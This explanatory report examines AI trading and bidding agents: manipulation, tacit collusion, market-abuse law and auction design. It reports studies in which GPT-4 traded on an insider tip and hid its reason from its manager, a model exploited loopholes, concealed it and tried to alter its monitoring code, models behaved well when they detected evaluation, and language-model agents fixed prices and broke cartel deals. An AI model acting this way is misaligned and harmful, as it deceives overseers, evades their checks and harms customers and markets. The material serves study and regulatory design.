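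Suppose good news raises a share's value from $10.00 to $10.50. The agents buy more than the news justifies, and the rising price attracts the followers. The agents then sell to them at, say, $10.90 before the price settles back to $10.50. In the simulations, the agents coordinated on this pattern of trading without sending each other messages. Learners that only reacted to past results did not trade this way. The behaviour is related to tacit collusion, but it also makes prices more volatile.

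Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over well to real markets because AI agents, unlike human subjects, don't know whether they are in a laboratory. But even if a Q-learning agent behaves the same way in both settings, the simulated followers may be easier to exploit than real ones.

### Must a capable agent find manipulation?

Wellman gives a reason to expect this behaviour beyond particular simulations. He describes agents that do arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences for the same asset in different markets, and ranks them from mild to aggressive. The mildest agent only searches for price differences. A more aggressive one enlarges them by moving the market, for example by spoofing. A still more aggressive agent might create new differences or, at the extreme, maliciously subvert markets.

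His ranking suggests an argument with four premises.

1. The agent chooses whatever it expects to earn the most.
2. Some manipulation earns more than honest trading does.
3. A capable agent considers enough actions to find it.
4. Nothing in the agent's goal separates a price difference that it finds from one that it causes.

If all four hold, the agent will manipulate unless somebody draws a boundary.

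The second premise depends on enforcement. If spoofing gains K $2 each time but leads to a $50 fine one time in ten, K loses $3 per attempt on average. But a fine deters a learning agent only if the agent's reward includes it, and regulators often impose penalties years after the trades.

The third premise fails for some agents. Byrd's learner that couldn't place waiting orders had no way to spoof. An agent trained only on replayed past prices also can't discover spoofing, because those prices don't react to its orders. It could still learn to spoof if it keeps learning in a live market.

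Language models are the main challenge to the fourth premise. A Q-learner starts with no information about the law, but a language model has been trained on text about spoofing and insider trading, and its developers have usually trained it to refuse illegal requests. The model therefore has other goals even when its owner writes only "make a profit".

### How language models behave

The best-known early experiment concerned insider trading, or trading on confidential information that would move the price. In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn used GPT-4, then a leading model, as an autonomous share trader at a simulated company. The model received an insider tip about a lucrative trade and was told that management disapproved of insider trading. It traded on the tip anyway and consistently hid the real reason when it reported to its manager, though nobody had instructed it to do either.

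The experiment showed that training a model to be honest and harmless didn't guarantee lawful trading under pressure. However, the model it tested is now outdated, and insider trading is a different offence from manipulation.

The attacks by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, pressure newer models to break such rules, so their success rates don't measure how often a model would manipulate when its owner only wants a profit.

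Training for profit could also weaken a model's restraint. According to *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, further training on a narrow task can cause a model to misbehave outside that task, and the effect appears stronger in more capable models. The report describes a study by the AI developer Anthropic in which a model rewarded for completing programming tasks learned to exploit loopholes, concealed this and tried to change the code that monitored it. The study didn't involve trading, but an agent that learns from its profits has a similar incentive to exploit loopholes.

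Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safe behaviour for a language model than for a Q-learner. AFM notes that models sometimes comply because they detect an evaluation, so Goldstein's assurance that AI agents don't distinguish an experiment from a real market may not hold for language models. More direct tests are beginning to appear, and *TradeGauntlet* (2026) includes language models among the traders it uses to test compliance controls.

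### Laws that depend on intent

Language models and Q-learners pose different problems for a court. If a language-model agent writes "show a large buy order to lift the price, then cancel", an investigator has something like an incriminating e-mail. But the stated reason may not be the real one, and AFM advises checking a model's text against the source data before treating it as evidence. A Q-learner such as Byrd's agent leaves only a table of numbers, with no written reason for its orders.

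The law also differs by jurisdiction. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024) examines how far EU and US rules depend on a wrongdoer's state of mind.

| Rule | Does it depend on intent? |
|---|---|
| US spoofing ban for commodities and derivatives | Yes, the trader must intend to cancel the order before it fills |
| US ban on manipulating securities | Yes, successful enforcement requires evidence of intentional misconduct |
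| EU administrative ban (Market Abuse Regulation) | Not necessarily, though authorities usually need evidence of a state of mind such as negligence |
| EU criminal law (Market Abuse Directive) | Yes, though the directive doesn't rule out prosecution for recklessness |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading (MiFID II) | No, firms must test that their algorithms don't behave in unintended ways |

Suppose an investment firm deploys Byrd's learner without knowing that it spoofs. The CFTC's guidance states that reckless trading doesn't count as spoofing, so Byrd thinks the firm may not have broken the US spoofing ban. In the EU, an authority could act against the firm without proving intent and also ask whether the firm had tested the learner properly. If staff see the pattern of orders and leave the learner running, the firm will find it much harder to deny intent anywhere.

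EU law has gaps too. Azzutti notes that national authorities enforce it and criminal penalties differ between countries, but a single agent can trade in several of them. The ban also excludes immediate trades in foreign currency. MiFID II's testing duty applies to investment firms, so it doesn't cover a private investor who downloads an agent and connects it to a broker.

### Whether the law needs to change

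Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl conclude in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* that existing rules miss some of the special risks of AI trading. They propose requirements that are stricter for riskier systems and cover a system's whole life cycle, with checks before deployment and further measures afterwards.

Azzutti goes further and proposes defining manipulation by the harm it does to markets instead of by intent. One version he discusses would prohibit trading that puts pressure on a price without information to justify it. Designers could then give an agent a measurable limit, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove intent.

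But honest trades can put the same pressure on a price. In the earlier example, an agent sold 1,000 shares because its owner wanted to sell that day, and the price fell by 6%. The sale did harm, and no news about the company justified it. A harm-based rule would have to excuse such sales without excusing manipulators who claim they needed cash. Azzutti concedes that adequate information is hard to define.

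For criminal cases, he proposes treating an agent's trades as acts of the firm, as the law already does with employees' acts, and convicting the firm if it was reckless. A firm under suspicion would have to explain, with documentation, the agent's behaviour and the firm's precautions. This seems more workable than redefining manipulation. An honest market maker could explain why it expected to gain if its quotes filled, but a firm running Byrd's learner would struggle to explain the waiting orders. Authorities would still have to define careful practice.

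Others think existing law is enough. Hall, the Bank of England committee member, asked for better governance instead of new regulations. Azzutti cites scholars who would rely on prosecuting individual traders and risk managers. They argue that the threat of personal punishment deters better than a corporate penalty, and that the high standard of proof limits convictions to the worst offences. Azzutti replies that it may be impossible to identify who was responsible when many people built, supplied and supervised the system.

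AFM takes a position in between. It holds that firms are already fully responsible for their algorithms, however complex, and that MiFID II already requires testing, monitoring and records. But it wants firms to show after each retraining that their safeguards still work, since further learning can weaken them. Firms would keep a history of model versions, retraining, changes to the agent's goal and human interventions. Each agent that can send or cancel orders would have a named person or company responsible for it, and any agent created by that agent would inherit its regulatory status.

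These duties suit learning agents better than the US spoofing ban does, because a firm can breach them by neglecting a test, even if it never intended any manipulation. It still seems right for criminal punishment to require intent or recklessness, because otherwise an honest designer who tested an agent carefully could go to prison for what it learned.

Goldstein's agents are harder to deal with under any of these proposals. Each one bought and sold shares without cancelling any orders, and none communicated with the others. He argues that regulators may need a new approach, because they have traditionally looked for communication or intent. A firm that tested one agent alone might find nothing wrong, since the agents learned to pump the price by trading alongside each other.

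## Collusion between bidding and trading agents

Agents that meet in the same market thousands of times can also learn to compete less. Suppose two agents bid in first-price auctions for advertising slots worth $1.00 to each of them, with bids in steps of 5 cents and ties settled by a coin toss. If the agents compete, both bid 95 cents and each makes an average of 2.5 cents a slot. If both bid 30 cents instead, each makes an average of 35 cents, and the website selling the slots loses more than two thirds of its revenue. Economists use the term tacit collusion for agents holding bids or prices away from the competitive level without any agreement.

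### What counts as tacit collusion

Two bids of 30 cents don't prove collusion, because they have at least four possible explanations.

| Why both agents bid 30 cents | Is there an agreement? | What happens if one agent tries 35 cents? |
|---|---|---|
| Cartel | Yes | It gains at once, but breaks the agreement |
| Tacit collusion | No | It gains at once, but its rival's response wipes out the gain |
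| Parallel reaction to the same news (slots are now worth only 35 cents) | No | It gains nothing |
| Failure to learn | No | It gains, and would keep bidding more if it learned this |

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, define an outcome as collusive if the participants earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short term by deviating, at the others' expense. Their definition excludes parallel reaction but includes agents that keep bidding low without ever learning what a higher bid would earn. Some economists would call an outcome collusive only if the agents sustain it by punishing each other for deviating.

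Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so it can't happen without agreement or intent. He has a point about the ordinary meaning of the word. The distinction matters in court, but it matters less to the website, which loses the same revenue with or without an agreement.

### The collusion index

Dou and colleagues measure the extent of collusion with an index:

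(observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit).

The index runs from 0, for full competition, to 1, when the agents earn as much as a perfect cartel. If agents would earn 10 under competition and 20 as a perfect cartel, and they actually earn 17, the index is (17 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.7. The two advertising agents would each make 47.5 cents per slot if they acted as a perfect cartel and bid 5 cents, so bidding 30 cents gives an index of 32.5 ÷ 45, or about 0.72.

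The index measures how much the agents gain but not why. It also requires the competitive and cartel profits, which a researcher can calculate in a simulation but can rarely observe in a real market.

### Traders who learn to hold back

Most of the early evidence comes from Q-learning, the method behind the agent that learned to spoof. After each action, a Q-learner updates its estimate of that action's value in that situation:

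new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + ρ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α is the weight on new experience and ρ is the weight on future profit. Suppose α is 0.1, ρ is 0.9, and an agent estimates that a bid of 30 cents is worth 300 cents in total. It bids 30 cents, makes a profit of 35 cents, and its highest estimate for any bid in the next situation is 310 cents. Its new estimate for the 30-cent bid is 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × (35 + 279) = 301.4 cents. Its estimates for all other bids stay the same, even if they are badly wrong.

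Dou and colleagues put such learners into a simulated securities market with four kinds of participants.

- Speculators, two in the main version, know what the security will be worth at the end of the period. The Q-learners play this role.
- Noise traders buy or sell at random, for example because they need cash.
- Investors who ignore news buy more when the price is below its usual level and less when it is above.
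- A market maker sets the price, trying to keep it accurate while holding few securities itself.

A speculator's own purchases raise the price it pays. Suppose a security usually trades at $10.00 but is about to be worth $11.20, and each unit bought raises the price by a hundredth of a cent. Without noise, the two speculators would trade as follows.

| | Speculators buy | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
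| Both compete | 4,000 each | $10.80 | $1,600 each |
| Both act as a cartel | 3,000 each | $10.60 | $1,800 each |
| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | $10.75 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

When both speculators hold back, they each earn more, and the price ends up 60 cents from the true value instead of 40. But either one could earn an extra $225 by no longer holding back while the other still does. In the simulations, the learners found two ways to keep holding back without exchanging messages or being instructed to.

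One way to sustain collusion is punishment. If one speculator abandons cautious trading and both then compete for a few periods, each of those periods costs the deviator $200, which makes deviating unprofitable. The speculators can't see each other's orders, but each remembers the last price and the last true value. If the price moved further than cautious trading would explain, one of them probably deviated. Dou and colleagues describe how Q-learners reach this pattern.

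1. At first the agents choose mostly at random. Trading hard pays well against random rivals, so they all begin to do it.
2. Once they all trade hard, their profits fall to the competitive level.
3. Occasional experiments show that caution earns more after a period in which the price moved only moderately. As more agents become cautious, moderate price moves become normal.
4. After a large price move, trading hard is still the best choice, so all the agents do it for a while. This works as a punishment, although the agents have no concept of punishing anyone.

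Trading agents can also collude through a shared learning bias. Suppose trading hard either makes $1,100 or loses $900, with equal chances, while trading cautiously always makes $80. Trading hard is better on average, at $100. An agent that loses $900 early on will underestimate the value of trading hard and rarely try it again, so its estimate stays too low. An agent that makes $1,100 will keep trading hard until its estimate falls to about $100. Mistakes that favour caution therefore last longer than mistakes that favour trading hard. Because the rivals make the same mistake, they all earn more than they would under competition.

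| | Punishment | Shared learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little noise trading and many investors who ignore news | Heavy noise trading, or few investors who ignore news |
| Effect of more speculators | Less collusion | Less collusion |
| Effect of less noise trading | More collusion | Less collusion |
| Effect of more weight on future profit | More collusion | Almost none |

Colluding speculators can punish a defector only if prices are informative, because noise hides who defected. Punishment also requires many investors who ignore news. Without them, the market maker concentrates on inferring the true value from orders, so speculators must trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and prices reveal little about what each one did.

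The latest account is Goldstein's paper for the European Central Bank, which calls punishment "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity". It reports collusion when noise is low and when it is high, but not in between. In both cases, the market becomes less liquid and prices become less informative about true values. A regulator that measured only these effects couldn't tell which mechanism caused them, and a remedy for one might worsen the other. For example, reducing noise would weaken the learning bias but make punishment easier.

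### Bidders who drift back to low bids

The advertising example follows *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022). In 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, two Q-learners bid for an item worth 1 to each of them, choosing from 19 bids between 0.05 and 0.95. Under second-price rules, average revenue was 0.95, the competitive level. Under first-price rules it was 0.24, which works out to a collusion index of about 0.79.

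These agents kept no record of past auctions except their value estimates, so they couldn't learn to punish a rival for a particular bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz instead trace the low bids to a cycle.

1. Both agents bid 0.30, and each makes 0.35 on average.
2. One tries 0.35, wins every time and makes 0.65. The other now makes nothing and starts trying different bids.
3. Both settle on 0.35. Each now makes only 0.325, which is less than it remembers making at 0.30.
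4. Both return to 0.30, and the cycle can begin again.

In a second-price auction, the winning agent pays its rival's bid however high its own is, so it has no reason to lower its bid afterwards. But the winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, so it saves money by bidding only just above its rival, which keeps pulling both bids down.

The cycle stopped when bidders were told the lowest bid that would have won. Each agent could then calculate what every possible bid would have earned, not only the one it had submitted. At step 3, it would find that bidding 0.30 now wins nothing against a rival at 0.35, and would lower its estimate of that bid's value. Bids rose almost to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions to first-price rules.

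Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that agents that remember what their rivals did might instead use the same information to monitor each other and collude, for example by taking turns winning.

### Language models that raise prices without talking

The text used to train language models includes accounts of price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether this makes collusion faster. Two GPT-4 agents each set the price of one firm's product for 300 rounds. Each could see all recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for the next round. They couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them to collude or that the rival was a computer. Their main instruction was to maximise long-run profit.

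Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompt wordings. The first repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to those of a perfect cartel.

In February 2026 they repeated that wording with GPT-5.2. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 for a cartel. The index is therefore about 0.43, lower than GPT-4's but far from competitive. The behaviour outlasted one generation of models, but OpenAI has since released stronger ones, which may behave differently.

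The agents' notes helped explain the high prices. Fish and colleagues reran early rounds with an agent's notes replaced by a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the price rose by about 5% of the cartel's markup over cost. Inserting a plan to undercut the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. These experiments are better evidence than the notes alone because they show that changing the notes changes the price. The agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival did, which is consistent with punishment, and they responded more strongly under the prompt wording that led to higher prices.

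Fish and colleagues also tested first-price auctions, in 24 runs with GPT-4. Agents reminded that lower winning bids mean higher profits made 11.5% of the item's value per auction, while those reminded that higher bids win more often made 0.6%. Members of a cartel bidding almost nothing would each have made about 50%, so the index is roughly 0.23 for the first wording and 0.01 for the second. Both groups were told the lowest bid that would have won. This information had restored competition between Q-learners, but it didn't prevent low bids by language models.

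*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 simulation in which language-model firms with lasting memory divided up the markets for several goods without communicating, each specialising in some of the goods. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used language models as both buyers and sellers in a continuous market, which is closer to a stock exchange. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. They also colluded sooner and more strongly under pressure to raise profits, and less under regulatory oversight. Mixing models from two developers didn't always reduce collusion, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers compromised with buyers more than GPT-4.1 sellers did.

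### Language models that form cartels

Models that can write to each other sometimes propose a cartel openly instead of colluding tacitly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs a contest in which each model manages a simulated vending machine and tries to finish with the most money. According to Futurism, the machines stand at the same location, which leads to price wars. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival fixed the price of bottled water at $3.

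Later models have not improved steadily. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models had. Claude Fable 5 reversed this progress. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it was the only model to start price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

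In a simulated vending contest reported in summer 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could e-mail each other under pseudonyms (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that all three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 immediately after the others agreed.

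Breaking the price agreement is profitable at first. If customers want 300 bottles and buy from the cheapest machine, each model sells 100 bottles at $2.15 and makes $65. At $2.14, Sol sells all 300 and makes $192, until the others respond. A cartel that doesn't punish undercutting may not last long, but an agent's written proposal to form one still puts its owner at risk, because competition authorities look for such evidence. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, as saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

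The vending contests are weaker evidence about markets than the controlled experiments, because Andon Labs reports on few runs and the models are trying to win a game. A model might be more careful if it believed real customers would pay the higher price. Still, a vending machine's price is an offer to sell, much like a limit order, and nothing in the contest taught the models to fix prices.

### Would this happen in a real market?

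Training time looks like the biggest obstacle to collusion between Q-learning agents. Dou and colleagues' agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which would take between about eight months and nearly 1,600 years running continuously at one period a second. Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms usually train such programs in simulated markets first. This only partly answers the objection, because agents trained separately by two firms have had no chance to learn how to punish each other. Language models avoid the problem more convincingly, since GPT-4 agents reached high prices within 300 rounds with no extra training.

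Most experiments also pair an agent with a copy of itself. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) links Banchio and Skrzypacz's result to specific versions of Q-learning used by both bidders. Fish and colleagues tested differing agents by giving one of their two wordings to each firm. Prices stayed above the competitive level, though the agent with the profitability wording charged less than it did against a copy of itself. Identical agents are also more plausible with language models than with Q-learners, because many owners rent the same few models and could copy the same instructions.

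A third difference is the number of competitors. Three Q-learners in the first-price auction had more trouble sustaining collusion unless they put more weight on future profit. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added an outside bidder who bid at random, the two agents mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, above the 0.50 that would have been best for them together. Thousands of traders may compete to buy or sell a large company's shares, and any of them can offer a better price than a colluding group. Collusion seems more likely where the same few agents meet repeatedly, as in auctions for narrow advertising audiences or electricity in a small area.

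The results also depend on settings the researcher chooses. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) points out that the main bidding systems on large advertising platforms spread a fixed budget over many auctions, rather than learning the value of each bid as Q-learners do. The advantage of second-price rules may therefore not carry over to them. Dou and colleagues found collusion across a broad range of learning settings, so their result is less likely to come from one lucky combination, but all of their speculators were Q-learners. For language models, sensitivity to settings is partly a reason for concern, because an owner can raise prices by changing one harmless-looking sentence.

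Evidence from real markets is limited. Banchio and Skrzypacz cite research by Assad and colleagues that links automated pricing to higher margins at German petrol stations. There is no comparable evidence for financial markets because, as Goldstein notes, researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms. The experiments justify testing agents for collusion before deployment, but they don't show that collusion is already common among trading agents.

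### What a designer can change

A designer can change the agent's objective, its memory and what it learns about rivals. None of these works for every kind of agent.

Making agents put less weight on future profit did almost nothing to the learning bias in Dou and colleagues' market. It should weaken punishment, because an impatient agent cares less about retaliation. It also had little effect on GPT-4. When Fish and colleagues added an instruction that profit received sooner is preferable, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes.

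Reminding the agent that lower prices sell more was more effective, and it may benefit the owner, since the agent with this reminder earned more when agents with the two wordings met. But two owners who both leave it out earn more than two who both include it, so they still have a reason to prefer the wording that hurts customers. An agent that only has to buy 1,000 shares by four o'clock doesn't need an instruction to maximise long-run profit, and its owner can judge it by the price it gets.

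Limiting memory has similar trade-offs. Dou and colleagues found that a longer record of past prices and orders strengthens collusion by punishment, so a designer could withhold rivals' past behaviour from the agent. But Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents kept bids low with almost no memory. The agent must also still keep track of its own orders, or it may buy twice after a timeout. Removing GPT-4's notes made it worse at ordinary pricing. It found the most profitable price for a firm without competitors in 12 of 12 runs with its notes, but in only 6 of 12 without them.

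A Q-learner should receive data on what each of its possible bids would have earned, but it doesn't need its rivals' identities. It should also keep retrying actions that it abandoned after a few bad results. A language-model agent shouldn't have a way to message competitors unless its job requires one, because messages increased collusion between sellers and made the vending cartels possible.

After any change to the model or its instructions, the designer can run the agent in a simulated market against copies of itself and against a rival that always competes, and calculate the index each time. Asking the model whether it would collude cannot replace these tests. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no and called the practice illegal and unethical.

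## Auction rules that make honest bids the best bids

Testing every agent for manipulation and collusion is laborious, and an auction's operator usually can't inspect its bidders' software, but the operator does control the rules. Under some rules, an agent that reports what the goods are worth to its owner always does at least as well as one that misreports that value, so an agent designed only to maximize profit has no reason to learn to misreport. Economists call such an auction strategy-proof.

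### Why truthful bidding is best in a second-price auction

Suppose three bidders value an item at $10, $8 and $5. If all three bid their values under second-price rules, the first bidder wins, pays the highest losing bid, $8, and gains $2.

To see why none of them can do better, let v be a bidder's value and h the highest bid from anyone else.

- If h is below v, bidding v wins the item for h and gains v − h. Any other bid above h gives exactly the same result, and a bid below h gains nothing.
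- If h is above v, bidding v loses and costs nothing. A bid above h would win the item for more than it is worth, at a loss of h − v.

(If h equals v, the bidder gains nothing whether it wins or loses.) So no bid does better than v, whatever the others do. The $10 bidder can't lower its price by bidding $9, and it would miss a $2 gain by bidding $7. The $8 bidder could win by bidding $11, but it would pay $10 and lose $2.

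Under first-price rules, the $10 bidder would like to bid just over $8, so it has to guess what its rivals will bid. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes language-model agents that bid for steps of a shared task. Truthful bidding simplifies their software, because under second-price rules the agents just bid their estimated value. For first-price rules, the designers compared four methods of calculating how far below that value to bid.

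### Several goods at once

The combinatorial Vickrey auction described earlier extends the idea to several goods. It is better known as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, after the three economists who developed it. The payment rule given earlier looks like this in symbols, where pᵢ is bidder i's payment and a* is the allocation with the highest total of bids:

pᵢ = max over a of Σ bⱼ(a) − Σ bⱼ(a*), with both sums over every bidder j except i.

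Here bⱼ(a) is what bidder j bid for the goods it would receive in allocation a. Bidder i therefore pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others. If three bidders value a single item at $10, $8 and $5, the others would get $8 of value without the winner and none with it, so the winner pays $8.

Truthful bidding is best here because of how the payment enters the bidder's profit:

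profit of i = vᵢ(a*) + Σ bⱼ(a*) − (an amount that i's bid can't affect).

Bidder i wants the allocation that maximises its own value plus the others' bids. The auction chooses the allocation that maximises i's bid plus the others' bids, so if i bids its true value, the auction chooses the allocation i wants.

### One bidder under two names

This proof assumes that each bidder submits one bid. An agent can often open a second account in seconds, and then the guarantee may fail.

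Suppose L wants goods A and B together and bids $8 for the pair, while S values each good at $3. If both bid honestly, L wins and pays $6. But S can register two names, S1 and S2, and bid $8 for A under one and $8 for B under the other. These bids total $16, more than L's $8, so S wins both goods.

- Without S1, the best total is $8, from either L or S2. With S1 present, S2's bid still counts for $8. S1 pays $8 − $8 = $0.
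- The same calculation for S2 also gives $0.

| How S bids | Winner | Winner pays | S gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 for each good, under one name | L | $6 | $0 |
| $8 for each good, under one name | S | $8 | −$2 |
| $8 for each good, under two names | S | $0 | $6 |

The seller loses $6 of revenue, and the goods go to a bidder who values them less than L does.

S can lose money this way, however. If another bidder, T, offers $7 for A, then S1 pays $7 for A and S2 pays nothing for B, so S spends $7 on goods worth $6 to it. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) likewise gives one example in which false names help the attacker and one in which they hurt. S could avoid the loss if the auction let S1 withdraw after seeing the result, because S2 would keep B for nothing. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies auctions that also resist this stronger attack.

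*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that a bidder in a VCG auction never gains by using false names if the other bidders' combined valuation is submodular, meaning that the value an extra good adds never rises as they get more goods. L's valuation breaks this condition because A alone is worth nothing to L but adds $8 once L has B. For identical goods, the condition holds if no bidder values another unit more than the one before. False names are therefore a greater concern in auctions for land or radio frequencies, which bidders often want in packages, than in auctions for identical units.

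### What false-name-proof rules give up

In a false-name-proof auction, no bidder gains by using several names. One such auction sells A and B only as a pair, under second-price rules. L then wins for $6, and S can't gain from a second name because extra bids can only raise the price it would pay.

But suppose S1 and S2 are two real people who each value their good at $8. The best allocation is worth $16, and selling the goods as a pair yields only $8. The bids are the same as when S cheats, so no one can tell from the bids alone whether they came from two honest people or one dishonest one.

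*False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) reports that Yokoo and co-authors developed several false-name-proof auctions but proved that no false-name-proof auction can also be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, a false-name-proof auction of m goods can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible total value. This limit falls from two thirds for two goods to one fifth for nine.

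These are worst cases, and a typical auction may lose much less. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) suggests designing auctions around bidders' likely valuations, which can give better guarantees.

Sun and colleagues compare the assumptions behind three kinds of procedure.

| Procedure | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| VCG auction | One owner can't gain by misreporting or using false names | The bidders' valuations meet a condition similar to submodularity |
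| Leveled division set auction, a false-name-proof design | The same | The operator has fixed the possible packages and minimum prices |
| Faithful distributed implementation, in which the participants' own computers run the procedure | One participant can't gain by misreporting or miscalculating | The other participants follow the procedure |

None of these guarantees covers collusion between different owners. In the first example, the $8 bidder could agree to stay out in return for a share of the savings, and the price would drop from $8 to $5.

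Checking who owns each account avoids the efficiency loss, but a registry that only links each name to a digital key doesn't stop one owner from registering a thousand names. An operator selling packages should probably accept the less efficient rules if the agents are anonymous, but has less need to if it can reliably identify their owners.

### Batch auctions as a remedy for races of speed

On a continuous order book, an agent can also profit by being faster than others. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that continuous trading itself creates the race for speed.

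Suppose a market maker has 100 shares on offer at $10.02, and public news raises their value to $10.10. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while ten fast traders try to buy the shares. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if all eleven are equally fast, a buyer gets in first ten times out of eleven, and the market maker loses $8 each time. To cover such losses, it widens the gap between its buy and sell prices, which makes trading more expensive for ordinary investors.

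More competition doesn't remove the profit from price gaps. Budish and co-authors studied gaps between the prices of two securities that track the same US share index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

They propose replacing continuous trading with very frequent call auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. The market maker's cancellation then counts if it arrives before the batch closes. A trader who is one millisecond faster benefits only from news in the last millisecond of each batch, or about 1% of the time. If several traders still want the underpriced shares, they have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $10.10. Unlike a continuous book, a call auction also ensures, as Niu and Parsons point out, that if a trader's order fills, so do all the more competitive orders on the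 same side.

There are practical objections to batch auctions. An agent buying on one exchange and selling on another may complete only half of the trade if their batches close at different times. An exchange that switches alone could lose customers who want to trade immediately. Like the earlier call auctions, batch auctions aren't strategy-proof, so an agent can still gain by understating its limit or pushing the clearing price.

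Language-model agents benefit mostly indirectly from frequent batch auctions. A model that takes five seconds to respond is too slow both for the race in a continuous market and for batches run every tenth of a second. It may still pay less to trade if market makers narrow the gap between their buying and selling prices. Batches a minute apart would give the model time to respond, but everyone else would have to wait too.

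### Do language models bid truthfully?

A strategy-proof auction makes truthful bidding the best choice, but an agent may not recognise this. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran auctions with three bidders whose values were random amounts up to $49. They told each model to maximise its expected profit. In theory, a bidder with a value of $30 should bid $30 under second-price rules and $20 under first-price rules. The table gives the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid.

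| Bidder | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| People (estimated from published experiments) | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Second-price rules helped people and the three larger models that don't reason at length before bidding. They didn't help the small Llama model, and GPT-5-mini, which does reason at length, didn't need them. People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, whereas most of the models that made errors bid too little.

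GPT-5-mini bid less accurately when the item was worth the same amount to everyone but each bidder had only a noisy estimate of that amount. Its bids then differed from the theoretical bid by 14.8%, even under second-price rules. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and overpay, so bidders should bid below their estimates. This matters for shares, whose future value is largely the same for everyone.

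An ascending auction makes the best strategy easier to see. The price rises in steps, and bidders choose at each step whether to stay or leave. The last remaining bidder pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. An agent that values the item at $10 can see that leaving at $6 gains nothing and that staying until $10 can't lose it money. It doesn't need to think about other bidders' bids.

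*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared ascending auctions with sealed bids for four older models. Gemma 3 27B underbid by an average of $5.30 in sealed second-price auctions but only $0.30 in ascending ones. GPT-4o's average error fell from $3.30 to $0.50. However, an ascending auction requires the agent to respond many times. When Shah and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini in one, it stated the right strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it recorded no bids.

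### How instructions change the bids

Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed second-price auction and changed the prompt text. The table shows the average distance between bid and value for the same four models.

| Text added to the prompt | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the bidder wins or loses, and what it pays | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| The bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
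| Consider the worst case for each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Consider what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Be averse to risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

Explaining the payments improved the models' bidding, while asking them to think about their rivals made it worse. The two improvements narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for all 20 prompts tested. The most common strategy was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction. GPT-4o also did this in second-price auctions, bidding about 88% of its value, compared with about 82% in first-price auctions.

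The models' explanations were a poor guide to their bids. After the reminder that a bid decides only who wins, the models bid better, but none of their 600 plans repeated that point. The prompt about worst cases raised the share of plans that discussed them from 2% to 43%, with no clear improvement in the bids.

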